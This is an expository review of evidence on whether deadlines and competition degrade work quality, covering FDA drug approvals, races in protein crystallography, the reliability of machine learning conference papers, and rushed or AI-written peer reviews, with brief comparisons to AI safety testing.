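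Review deadlines can't explain this pattern, because they are counted from the date of each application. An annual quota can't explain it either, since the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think regulators want to finish pending work before a break. They cite research that found similar spikes in patent approvals and court decisions, though a spike alone doesn't show that anyone did worse work.

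Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported side effects, including more hospitalisations and deaths, than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The December surge in approvals was especially large when regulators had approved few drugs earlier in the year, and drugs approved in those Decembers had even more reported side effects.

Difficult drugs naturally use more of their allotted review time, but they have no obvious reason to be approved in December, so differences in difficulty are less likely to explain the December results than the results for review deadlines. Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than others and had not spent unusually long under review. Companies also did not seem to time their applications to get a December decision.

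Regulators still choose which drugs to clear before a holiday. They might approve borderline cases they would otherwise have held longer, which would mean they had lowered their standard rather than misread the evidence. Side-effect reports are also an imperfect measure, because drugs with more users collect more reports. Cohen and colleagues checked their US results against data on how widely people used each drug.

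By one rough estimate, rushed drug reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The estimate leaves out the patients whom earlier approval helped. If regulators are normally too cautious, some of the hurry might do more good than harm.

An AI company's chosen release date is the same kind of deadline. The company probably has stronger reasons to hurry, since it earns money from the release, while a regulator gains little more than a smaller backlog and a better count of completed reviews.

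### Why scientists might publish too soon

Scientists can also hurry when they have no deadline, because they fear someone else will publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) built a mathematical model of this problem and tested it on protein structures.

In the model, two scientists have the same idea. Each decides how much to spend on starting the project, for example by trying to grow a protein crystal, and spending more raises the chance of success. A scientist who succeeds then chooses how long to work before publishing. Extra time always improves the work, but by less and less. Neither scientist knows whether the other has started. The first to publish gets more credit, but the second still gets some.

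Someone who works for a time $m$ can expect a reward of

$$e^{-rm}\,P\,Q(m)\left[\pi\,\theta_1 + (1-\pi)\,\theta_2\right]$$

Here $P$ is the project's potential, or the value of a perfect result, and $Q(m)$ is the share of that potential the scientist achieves. Waiting raises $Q$ but lowers $\pi$, the chance of finishing first. The shares of credit for coming first and second are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and $e^{-rm}$ makes later rewards worth less.

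Suppose the rival has started with probability $g$, and could have done so at any time up to $\Delta$ before or after the first scientist. If both make the best choice, each stops when

$$\frac{Q'(m)}{Q(m)} = r + \frac{g\,(\theta_1-\theta_2)}{2\Delta\left[(1-\tfrac{g}{2})\,\theta_1+\tfrac{g}{2}\,\theta_2\right]}$$

The left side is how fast the work is improving, as a proportion of its current quality. The right side is the disadvantage of waiting, which is ordinary impatience plus the risk of losing credit. If a rival is more likely or the prize for coming first is bigger, the right side increases, so the scientist publishes while the work is still improving quickly.

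An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose scientists achieve a share $Q(m) = m/(1+m)$ of a project's potential after $m$ years of work, so one year achieves half and two years achieve two thirds. Suppose also that rewards lose value at 10% a year. A scientist with no rival works for 2.7 years and achieves 73% of the potential. If a rival is certain to have started within a year of the first scientist, and the runner-up gets half the credit, both scientists stop after 1.1 years and achieve only 52%.

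The project's potential $P$ doesn't appear in the second equation, so a scientist with no rivals would spend as long on a trivial problem as on an important one. Importance leads to rushing only because it attracts competitors, which raises $g$. The model therefore predicts that scientists rush the most important problems the most.

### Testing the model on proteins

To find a protein's shape, scientists usually grow it into crystals, fire X-rays at them, and fit a model of the atoms to the pattern that comes out. With more patience, they can grow better crystals, which give sharper data, and keep adjusting the model to improve the fit.

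The Protein Data Bank, a public database of these structures, calculates or checks several measures of quality, so authors can't improve their scores by misreporting them. Hill and Stein combined three of them into an index:

- the resolution, or how fine a detail the X-ray data show;
- how well the model fits about 10% of the data that the scientist set aside when building it;
- how many of the protein's building blocks sit at implausible angles.

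They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite its structure, using only facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein. The prediction is crude, since it explains only about 18% of the variation in citation rankings.

The main sample had 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. Among ordinary university and industry labs, high-potential projects (at the 90th percentile) were 3.8 percentage points more likely than low-potential ones (at the 10th) to end in a race between two teams, up from about 6%. Scientists finished the high-potential projects two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

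This is surprising because one might expect important problems to attract the most skilled teams. When Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead scientist, a quality gap of about half a standard deviation remained, so careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins can't entirely explain it. But the difference in time was no longer statistically significant in that comparison. Accounting for protein size, which is a good guide to how hard a protein is to solve, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth.

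Important proteins could still be harder for reasons other than size. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aimed to map as wide a range of protein shapes as possible. These groups had less need to publish first, and only about 20% of their structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% for other labs.

Quality also fell with potential in the genomics groups, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It fell by a further 0.4 standard deviations in ordinary labs, and Hill and Stein attribute this extra drop to competition. They consider the estimate cautious because the genomics groups may have felt some competition too. The estimate relies on the assumption that any hidden difficulty affected both kinds of lab equally, which is uncertain because the genomics groups tended to work on smaller and less-studied proteins.

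The genomics groups also submitted their structures sooner after collecting X-ray data, by over a year on average, yet their structures were at least as good. They were faster partly because the recorded time includes writing a paper, which they usually didn't do. The length of a safety evaluation can mislead in the same way, because a four-week window may include far less than four weeks of testing.

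### Fear of rivals

The most direct test of competition found a much weaker effect, with structures from actual races only 0.02 standard deviations worse than others, a difference that could easily be chance. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the fear of a rival, which recorded races measure poorly. A scientist may rush to beat a competitor who doesn't exist, or work calmly because they don't know about a real one.

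They therefore compared human proteins with proteins from other species. Human proteins attract more competition, probably because of their medical uses, but seem no more complex. Their structures took about two months less to complete and were 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. This supports the model only if competition is the sole reason for the difference in quality, which is hard to prove.

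A survey experiment avoided that problem by assigning competition at random, although the projects were imaginary. Hill and Stein surveyed 309 structural biologists, telling some that a rival was very likely and others that a rival was very unlikely. Those told to expect a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told a rival was very unlikely. Their score for planned quality checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower.

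That second figure may understate the harm. Respondents could answer yes, maybe or no to each check, so a scientist's score wouldn't change if they planned to do every check but less thoroughly. People may also be reluctant to admit they would skip a check. Scientists from fields as different as ecology and optics gave broadly similar answers, but the survey didn't include computer science. Fewer than one in ten of those contacted completed it.

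### The cost of fixing rushed work

Later teams made up about three quarters of the quality that ordinary labs had lost, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. It was also expensive, because improving a structure usually means starting again with new crystals. Using a price of around $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, depending on which repeats count as repairs. Prices from $80,000 to $160,000 per structure widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

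Rushed work is easier to repair in some projects than in others. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species in 1960. If he had rushed and covered only half of them, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. AstraZeneca's error in its COVID-19 vaccine trial was harder to fix. The company accidentally gave some volunteers half doses, probably because of extreme time pressure, and correcting that would have meant recruiting new volunteers.

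Safety tests also differ in how easily rushed work can be fixed later. If testers run out of time while writing a list of harmful requests, others can add to it, but an uplift trial that gives the wrong people access to the model may have to start again.

Like the scientists in Hill and Stein's model, AI companies compete to be first without knowing exactly how close their rivals are. If the comparison holds, they will hurry most on their most valuable models, which may also need the most testing. But a company can often update a model soon after release, so it can fix some flaws much more easily than a biologist can improve a bad structure. Hill and Stein also measured the quality of the scientists' main product, whereas safety testing is a separate task that a company could cut even while improving its model.

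Structural biologists once had less need to race. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that team to work out the structure. Several teams could compete to grow the crystals, which was the uncertain stage, and the winner could then take its time over the structure, where patience improved the result. This custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Some journals now try to reduce the pressure by promising not to penalise a paper because a rival published first.

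## Do conference deadlines make machine learning papers less reliable?

Conference deadlines probably make machine learning papers less reliable, but the size of the effect seems to be unmeasured. Machine learning has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank's quality scores, and no published study appears to isolate the effect of a deadline on whether a paper's results are right. There is decent evidence that authors work until the last minute and that published papers contain many mistakes, but the case for a link between the two is mostly argument and researchers' accounts of their own field.

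### Working up to the last hour

Iain Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, collected NeurIPS submission receipts from authors between 2003 and 2008. Each receipt had a running number and a time, so together they show how fast papers were arriving. His plot in *Conference submission times* rises sharply in the final hours, and some papers came in within minutes of the deadline or after it. The receipts record only the first upload of each paper, because replacing a file didn't create a new number. The last-minute rush was probably greater than the plot shows, since someone who uploaded a draft in the morning could keep changing it until the evening.

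Experiments should peak somewhat earlier than the writing. In *A Green(er) World for A.I*, Zhao, Frey and colleagues (2023) compared the monthly power use of MIT's SuperCloud, a computing cluster shared by researchers in several disciplines, with the number of AI conference deadlines in each month of 2020 and 2021. Power use rose steeply from about January 2021, ahead of several deadlines, and was well above that of the same months in 2020, although temperatures were similar.

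That evidence is suggestive at best. Power use on this cluster follows the weather almost exactly, because cooling takes more power in warm months, and many deadlines fall in spring and summer. The comparison year also included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which could have changed how people used the machines. Zhao and colleagues say they haven't shown a definite connection.

Individual research groups provide smaller-scale evidence of how deadlines affect computer use. In *Request at this week*, one group's booking list for graphics processors, a member asked for a "Special Event Reservation" in July 2024, citing the AAAI conference's August deadlines. Another member, working towards a different conference, still had three datasets to test, each taking a day and a half. *Submit to journals*, a blog post by the researcher katelee168, describes computers standing largely idle for weeks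 after a major deadline.

### Do late papers fare worse?

*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) compares submission times with ICLR's public decisions on 28,086 papers from 2017 to 2025. ICLR accepted about 44% of papers submitted at least a week early and about 43% of last-minute ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall acceptance rate of 38.9%, which is lower than both, or with a separate test in which papers submitted on the final day did clearly worse than those from the two weeks before.

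Across all the papers, the correlation between submission time and decision is between 0.05 and 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match, so submission time accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in decisions. With so many papers, even a correlation that small is statistically significant.

It also may not come from hurry, since a well-organised, well-funded team may both finish early and write better papers. But the data leave out withdrawn papers, which would hide some of the harm if authors who submit half-finished work are the most likely to withdraw it after bad reviews. Upload times are also a rough measure of hurry, for the same reason as Murray's receipts.

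Acceptance is a poor guide to reliability too, because reviewers rarely rerun experiments. Their scores don't predict influence well either. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), which followed up papers from NeurIPS 2014, found no significant correlation between accepted papers' scores and their later citation counts.

In one branch of physics, last-minute papers were cited more. The website arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, announces new ones in daily batches with a fixed cut-off time. *Last but not Least* (2010) looked at papers that came last in their batch. In high-energy theory, those submitted in the final 20 minutes before the cut-off had a median of 19.5 citations, significantly more than those that came last for other reasons. In high-energy phenomenology, a closely related field, both groups had a median of 12. One suggested explanation is that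 theorists face more competition and hurry to claim a result before somebody else does.

Citations measure interest in a paper, so the physics papers could have been both more important and less carefully done, like the protein structures Hill and Stein studied.

### What a late experiment leaves out

Suppose a new method scores one point higher than an older one on a benchmark, and that scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation σ of one point. If a team trains each method with n different random seeds and compares the averages, the standard error of the difference is

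$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical gap that chance alone would produce between two equally good methods. Suppose also that each run takes 12 hours and the team can do four at once.

| Seeds per method | Standard error (points) | Chance that two equal methods differ by a point or more | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 48% | 12 hours |
| 3 | 0.82 | 22% | 24 hours |
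| 10 | 0.45 | 2.5% | 60 hours |

A team with one day left before the deadline can run its experiment with only three random seeds. Even if its method is no better than the old one, there is more than a one-in-five chance that the results will differ by at least a point in either direction. Ten seeds would make a chance gap that large unlikely, but the team would have had to start a day and a half earlier.

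The variation in this example is invented, but real machine learning experiments have the same problem. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Bouthillier and colleagues, who found that chance variation in these experiments can affect reported results more than true differences between methods do.

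Choosing among variants inflates scores further. If a team trains five equally good versions of its method once each and reports the best score, that score will be too high by about 1.16 standard deviations on average, or 1.16 points here, because the team has picked the luckiest run. An equally good rival method that the team trained only once will therefore look more than a point worse on average. The team can avoid this bias by training the winning version again with fresh seeds and reporting only the new runs. With three seeds, that takes our team another 12 hours and makes the paper look less impressive.

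More time doesn't always make results more reliable. A team that uses an extra week to try 20 versions, and still reports only the best run, inflates its score by about 1.87 standard deviations. If a deadline had stopped the team at five versions, the reported score would have been more accurate.

Rival methods also need tuning, which means adjusting settings, such as how quickly a model learns, until the method works well. A team usually tunes its own method carefully, but if time is short it may run rival methods with whatever settings are readily available. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which new methods were often no better than older ones after a more thorough search of the settings.

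Teams short of time may also cut ablations, which test whether a method works as well with one part removed. A method with three new parts needs three ablations, and with three seeds each that adds nine runs, or 36 hours for our team. Without ablations, a team may report an accurate overall score but credit the wrong part of the method for it.

Researchers say that deadlines leave too little time for careful work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wrote in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* (2020) that in the rush before a deadline "there is not enough time to check things properly". He has seen a great many papers, but this is still an impression. The blogger katelee168 likewise describes people neglecting critical experiments and leaving the writing to the final hours.

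Lack of time isn't the only possible reason, though. After a workshop at NeurIPS 2019, Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues (2020), in *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning*, listed some of the same habits, including leaving rival methods untuned and omitting datasets on which a method did badly. They attributed these to a system that rewards researchers for the number of papers they publish. An untuned rival makes a new method look better, so some teams would skip the tuning even with plenty of time.

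### Untidy code

The code released with papers gives a partial test of the two explanations. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, searched nearly 3,500 public code repositories from papers at ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 for signs of good software practice. Few had automated tests. At ICML, 95% had a file introducing the code, but only 39.2% had one of the two standard files that list the other software a program needs, though some of the rest may have listed it elsewhere. Without such a list, a reader has to guess which versions the authors used, and may get different results or none.

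A deadline could easily explain missing tests, which take days to write, but a list of required software takes only a single command to produce. Wolter and Veeramacheneni point out that authors also have months between acceptance and the conference to tidy up. Their search of the code took place in 2025, after the 2024 conferences had ended, so haste before the deadline can't explain why so much was still missing. Habit seems a better explanation, along with how little anyone had to gain from cleaning up.

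They also describe the opposing view that skipping tests gives a group a competitive advantage by letting it finish sooner. If so, careful groups lose out to hasty ones whether or not there is a deadline.

### Can other people reproduce the results?

Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher, made the best-known attempt to measure how many papers in the field can be reproduced. *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, his 2020 article in The Gradient, reports that he reproduced 162 of the 255 papers he had tried to implement up to 2017, or about 64%. The count leaves out papers whose published code he had looked at. He had more success with papers that were easy to read, had fewer equations per page and stated their settings. Whether the authors had released their code made little difference.

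One person made all 255 attempts to reproduce papers, so his failures may reflect the limits of his expertise as much as problems with the papers. For instance, he couldn't reproduce any of the fairness papers he tried, but he doesn't conclude that the whole field is unsound. He regards his success rate as a lower bound on the share of papers that can be reproduced.

Raff emailed questions to 50 authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors didn't. Pineau and colleagues note that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to answer. But if the replies accounted for much of the difference, many of the failures came from missing details rather than false results. We would expect people who write the paper last and in a hurry to leave out details. Raff didn't record how rushed the authors were, so his data can't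 confirm that haste was the cause.

In 2019, NeurIPS tried to make papers more reliable by encouraging authors to release their code, adding a reproducibility checklist to the submission form, and running a challenge in which volunteers tried to repeat published results. The conference asked for code only for accepted papers, and not until final versions were due, so authors could clean up their code after the submission deadline.

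Around 40% of authors said they had supplied code at submission anyway. Reviewers reported noticing code in 5,298 cases, looking at it in 2,255 and finding it useful in 1,315. Papers with code got higher scores, but this may be because authors with solid results are more willing to share it. The programme seems to have encouraged openness, but these figures don't show that the results became more reliable.

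### Counting mistakes in published papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which accepts submissions at any time. They looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty proofs and tables that contradict the text. One copy of the model searched for errors and a second copy removed false alarms.

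| | Deadline | Errors per paper in the earliest period | Errors per paper in 2025 | Papers with a potentially serious error, all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Yes | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| ICLR | Yes | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| TMLR | No | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

The checker's reports are usually correct, but it misses many errors. Team members examined 316 of the reports and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If those rates hold across all the papers, the overall average of 4.7 reported errors per paper implies about 6.5 real ones. This estimate is rough because both samples were small, and the 83% comes from 60 papers that all had at least one potentially serious error.

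Most of the mistakes are minor. For example, an ICLR 2022 paper on robotics gives 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table, an inconsistency that a few more hours of checking might have caught. Other mistakes are more serious. In an ICLR 2020 paper, one wrong step in probability theory undermined three of the four main theoretical results, though more time might not have prevented that error.

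Of the reported errors, 54% were in mathematics, 9% in tables and figures, and 5% in cross-references. If last-minute assembly were the main cause of errors, we might expect more of them in tables, figures and cross-references. This is weak evidence against haste, though, because formulas also contain typing errors and papers in this field contain a lot of formulas.

The comparison with TMLR is more informative because the journal has no deadlines. In 2025, its papers had slightly more errors than ICLR's and slightly fewer than NeurIPS's. If deadlines caused most errors, TMLR's papers should have had noticeably fewer than either conference's. TMLR's overall share of serious errors is higher than ICLR's partly because the ICLR sample goes back to 2018, when papers had fewer errors. TMLR's papers may also differ in length or subject, and some may have begun as rushed conference submissions.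 The data therefore can't rule out an effect of deadlines, but they show no sign of a large one.

The checker also can't detect much of the damage that deadlines are most likely to do. It examines only the finished paper, so a hurried paper with correct formulas would pass even if a rival method had poor settings, its authors ran 20 versions and reported one, the result depended on a lucky random seed, or the code contained a bug.

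### Haste and its rivals

Bianchi and colleagues mention deadlines as one likely reason for the errors but don't test the idea. Having a deadline can't by itself explain the rise over time, because NeurIPS had one in 2021 as well as in 2025. Error counts also rose at TMLR, though by less. Something else must have changed, but that could be that the same deadlines began to put people under more pressure.

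Growth in submissions may be one cause of the rise in mistakes. ICLR received 1,013 submissions in 2018 and 19,619 for its 2026 meeting. Growth on that scale probably brings in less experienced authors and leaves fewer good reviewers per paper, so more mistakes get through. Longer papers don't seem to explain the rise, since it remained when the team checked only the first ten pages of the NeurIPS papers.

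AI tools may also affect how reliable papers are. Raffel suggests in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* that producing a mediocre paper may now take "a vanishingly small amount of human effort". One of his half-serious proposals is a print-only journal, so that submitting would take at least some work. AI could reduce haste by speeding up the writing, but it could also let people submit papers that no human has read closely. Those papers would contain errors even if the deadline were a year away.

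Students need papers to graduate and get jobs, and professors need them for tenure. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) listed these incentives, the field's rapid growth and a shortage of reviewers as possible causes of weak papers. The effects of incentives and deadlines are hard to separate because a deadline only causes stress if missing it matters.

### Would other ways of publishing help?

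Complaints about deadlines predate the current machine learning boom. *A Revised Publication Model for ECML PKDD* (2012), written for a European machine learning conference, collected arguments against publishing mainly through conferences, including that it had led to "deadline-driven short-term research". It also gave journals' slow decisions as a reason computer scientists hadn't switched to them.

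To get around this, Bengio proposed at the 2019 workshop that researchers post each paper online and submit it to a journal whenever it is ready, and that conferences choose their talks from the papers journals have accepted. Parts of the field already do something similar. Researchers who publish in TACL, a computational linguistics journal, can present their papers at any of three conferences.

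The UbiComp conference draws on a journal with four deadlines a year. Missing one deadline matters less under this system, but authors have more dates to rush for. Machine learning has had several big deadlines a year for some time, and researchers still submit at the last minute. Continuous submission therefore seems more promising than more frequent deadlines, although TMLR's error counts suggest that it wouldn't be enough by itself.

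NeurIPS is trying to give researchers more credit for checking published work. Its 2026 meeting has an official track, described in its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, for papers that test claims published since 2025. TMLR had to review and accept each paper by 30 September. Confirmations are as welcome as failures to reproduce, which gives researchers a reason to write up results that held. The track gives authors no extra time, but it makes it more likely that someone will catch a careless result. It is too new for anyone to know whether it changes how authors behave.

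Automated checking has the best direct evidence behind it. The checker from *To Err Is Human* costs less than 50 cents per paper to run, so authors could use it the night before a deadline. It proposed 207 corrections for errors that people had confirmed, and 157 of the corrections were right. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes an optional first stage of conference screening in which an AI system turns back papers that aren't ready for review. Its model of the process is based on how often reviewers agree, not on how often they are right, so it can't show whether the papers that got through would be more reliable. A checker that reads only the text also can't replace the missing training runs.

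### The case for keeping deadlines

Some people wouldn't finish a paper without a deadline. The clearest evidence of what happens when deadlines are removed comes from research grants. In 2015 the US National Science Foundation dropped the twice-yearly deadlines for four of its earth science programmes. According to OSP Fordham's *Experiment shows eliminating deadlines dramatically reduces submissions* (2016), the programmes received 804 proposals in 2014 but only 327 in the first 11 months of the new system. That is a fall of about 56% at an annual rate. The programmes had taken no proposals for the three months before the change, which should have created a backlog and made the fall look smaller.

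A before-and-after comparison could still reflect some other change in those years, so the research firm Mathematica built a comparison group from a weighted mix of programmes that had kept their deadlines. Its *No-Deadlines Synthetic Control and Exploratory Outcomes Analysis* estimates that two of the foundation's geoscience programmes received about 120 to 130 fewer proposals than they would have with deadlines.

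Such a drop in submissions might help an overloaded conference. Whether it helps science depends on whether the missing proposals were weak ones that people used to rush out for a deadline or good ones that people kept meaning to finish. Machine learning might also see a smaller drop than the grant programmes did, because fear of rivals would still push authors to submit.

Astronomers interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) described the deadlines for requesting telescope time as natural points at which to finish a paper, because having the last set of data in print helps an application. They also said that papers published too early often use unsound methods. One of them defended such papers on the grounds that a wrong result can start a useful argument, but that requires other people to be able to see what is wrong. In machine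 learning, a score picked as the best of five runs looks like any other score, so nobody will dispute it until someone reruns the experiment.

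## Do reviewers judge worse when reviews are late or rushed?

Late reviews were slightly shorter, less confident and more generous than punctual ones at NeurIPS 2014, which seems to be the only machine learning conference to have published a comparison. Haste may not explain these differences, and no published trial appears to have tested its effect by giving some conference reviewers more time than others. There is better evidence that reviewers miss serious errors whether or not they are late, and there is some evidence that they use AI more as the deadline approaches.

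### A few hours per paper

Conferences don't pay their reviewers. Some volunteer, and others have to review because they submitted a paper, as *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) explains. Reviewers for ICLR 2026 had two weeks to review an average of five papers each, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*.

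Rogers and Augenstein (2020), both experienced researchers, estimate in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* that a reviewer has only "a few hours" for each paper, but they did not measure the time. At three hours each, five papers would take 15 hours, which most reviewers have to fit around a full-time job.

*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) calls the growth in submissions "undoubtedly the main reason" for a decline in review quality. The obvious explanation would be that each reviewer now has more papers, but the totals don't show much of an increase. NeurIPS had 1,678 submissions and 1,474 reviewers in 2014, or 1.14 papers per reviewer. In 2025 it had 21,575 submissions and 20,518 reviewers, or 1.05 per reviewer, according to slides from NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). Most NeurIPS reviewers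 in 2014 had four papers. ICLR received 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people for its 2026 meeting, which is 4.2 each. (The average of five may count papers assigned instead of reviews finished.)

Conferences seem to have coped mainly by recruiting more reviewers. NeurIPS needed 14 times as many in 2025 as in 2014, and many of the new ones probably had less experience. That could make reviews worse even if each reviewer had as much time as before.

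Senior area chairs, who oversee decisions on large batches of papers, may be short of time too. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that they can't read every paper and so rely more on reviewers' scores. If so, a careless score is less likely to be noticed, but the paper gives no measurements to support its argument.

### Late reviews at NeurIPS 2014

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the NeurIPS review process in 2014. Reviews were due on 21 July, and authors could start replying to them on 4 August. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, they compared reviews that arrived before the deadline with those that arrived in the two weeks after it.

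| | Late reviews compared with punctual ones | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | About 0.1 points lower | 0.0005 |
| Quality score for the paper (1 to 10) | Higher | 0.00007 |
| Length of the review | About 4% shorter | 0.006 |
| Predicted impact of the paper (1 or 2) | Slightly higher | 0.06 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, and the fourth falls just short. All four are small, at around 5%. For a paper that would otherwise score 6 out of 10, a 5% increase is 0.3 points, so one late reviewer out of three raises the paper's average by 0.1. This would matter only for papers very close to the acceptance threshold.

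Late reviews might also make decisions less consistent. Two separate committees reviewed some of the 2014 papers, and the correlation between their scores fell while the organisers were chasing missing reviews, then recovered once reviewers began discussing the papers. But the experiment had too few papers to show that late reviews caused the dip.

Lateness is also a poor measure of haste. A late reviewer may have used the extra days to read the paper carefully, while someone who met the deadline may have written all their reviews on the final evening. The organisers had asked some of the late reviewers late, perhaps to replace people who had dropped out, and these reviewers may have been less confident because the paper was outside their field. Other reviewers may have put off the papers they found hardest to understand, in which case low confidence caused the delay.

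The same uncertainty affects the evidence on drug reviewers who finished close to a deadline. Comparing late and on-time reviews of the same paper would at least rule out differences between papers, but the published figures are averages over all reviews.

### How often committees disagree

Cortes and Lawrence designed the 2014 experiment to measure how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. They picked about 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. The committees made different acceptance decisions on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process.

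*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them (23%), and 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

Those two figures sound inconsistent, but most papers are rejected, so committees can agree on most papers and still choose very different programmes. If both committees accepted a share $p$ of papers at random, they would disagree on a share

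$$2p(1-p)$$

of them. The 2021 committees accepted 22.7%, so random decisions would have produced disagreement on 35.1% of papers. The real committees did about a third better than that. Some of their disagreements were also close calls. If a borderline acceptance and a clear rejection count as agreement, as do a borderline rejection and an ordinary acceptance, the disagreement rate falls to 16%.

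Both committees worked to the same timetable, so none of this shows that deadlines make decisions worse. An experiment on deadlines would need to give one committee more time than the other.

Reviewers would also disagree if they had all year. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the part of paper $i$'s score that all reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous reviewer $j$ is, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s personal opinion of paper $i$. Personal opinion accounted for half of the variation in scores after adjusting for generosity. Some of that could be carelessness, but some is real disagreement about what makes research interesting. Even co-authors, who know their papers far better than any reviewer, disagreed about a third of the time when NeurIPS asked them in 2021 to rank papers they had written together.

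Submissions increased more than fivefold between the two experiments, but decisions did not become detectably more arbitrary. The 2014 sample was small, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed. Reviewers can also be consistent without being accurate. If every reviewer were in a hurry and only checked whether a method beat the previous best score, the two committees might agree more often while judging the papers less well.

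### Reviews written by AI

A reviewer who is short of time can now ask a language model to write the review. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, estimated that AI wrote 15,899 of the ICLR 2026 reviews in full and that more than half of the reviews involved some AI. Emi's company, Pangram, sells AI-detection software. Its detector labeled none of the ICLR 2022 reviews, which were written before ChatGPT, as fully AI-generated.

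That check doesn't cover reviews that a person wrote and AI then rewrote, and detectors disagree about these. *Sem-Detect* (2026) ran two detectors on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's detector classed 24% as fully AI-generated, while the other classed only 5% that way but put far more in a middle category of human reviews refined by AI. Saha, Juneja and colleagues tested five detectors on reviews with different mixtures of human and AI writing, and all five made mistakes (*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, 2026). The 21% figure is therefore best read as one company's estimate, and the true share could be much lower.

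The clearest link to deadlines comes from *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024), which estimated how much of the text in a large set of reviews AI had written or substantially changed. The estimate was based on how often the reviews used adjectives that language models overuse, such as "commendable" and "meticulous", and did not require classifying individual reviews. At ICLR 2024, it was 8.8% for reviews submitted more than three days before the deadline and 11.3% for those submitted later. It was also higher for reviewers who reported low confidence and for those who were less likely to answer the authors' replies.

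Reviewers seem to turn to AI to save time when the deadline is close, but the increase is only 2.5 percentage points. Most of the AI text would probably have been there without the rush. People who leave reviews until the end may also care less about reviewing and be more willing to use AI at any time.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its 2026 submissions, because a reviewer linked to the paper had used AI after explicitly agreeing not to. The reviewers may have been short of time, though nobody seems to have asked them.

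It is harder to say whether AI reviews are worse. Emi found that they were longer than human reviews and gave higher scores. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) used Pangram's labels to compare how well human and AI scores predicted ICLR's decisions. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. But the comparison favours humans because they wrote most of the reviews, so their scores had more influence on the decisions and their averages usually covered more reviewers.

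A stronger objection is that AI reviews are too alike. Several reviewers are useful because they notice different things, but when Baumann and colleagues generated AI reviews for 60 papers, reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human ones did (0.88 against 0.81, on a measure where 1 is the maximum). The AI reviewers' scores were also easy to raise, increasing by an average of 0.45 points when a language model rewrote the papers without adding new results.

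### Trials of AI help for reviewers

ICLR ran a large randomised trial in 2025 in which an AI system read reviews and privately suggested improvements, mostly to vague comments. According to the NeurIPS slides, 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, about 17 percentage points more than in the group that received none. Human judges preferred the revised versions, but the change in acceptance rates wasn't statistically significant.

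Reviewers who submitted early were more likely to make changes. They had more time left, but they may also have been more conscientious. The trial gave reviewers a new tool without changing their hours or number of papers, so it can't separate these explanations.

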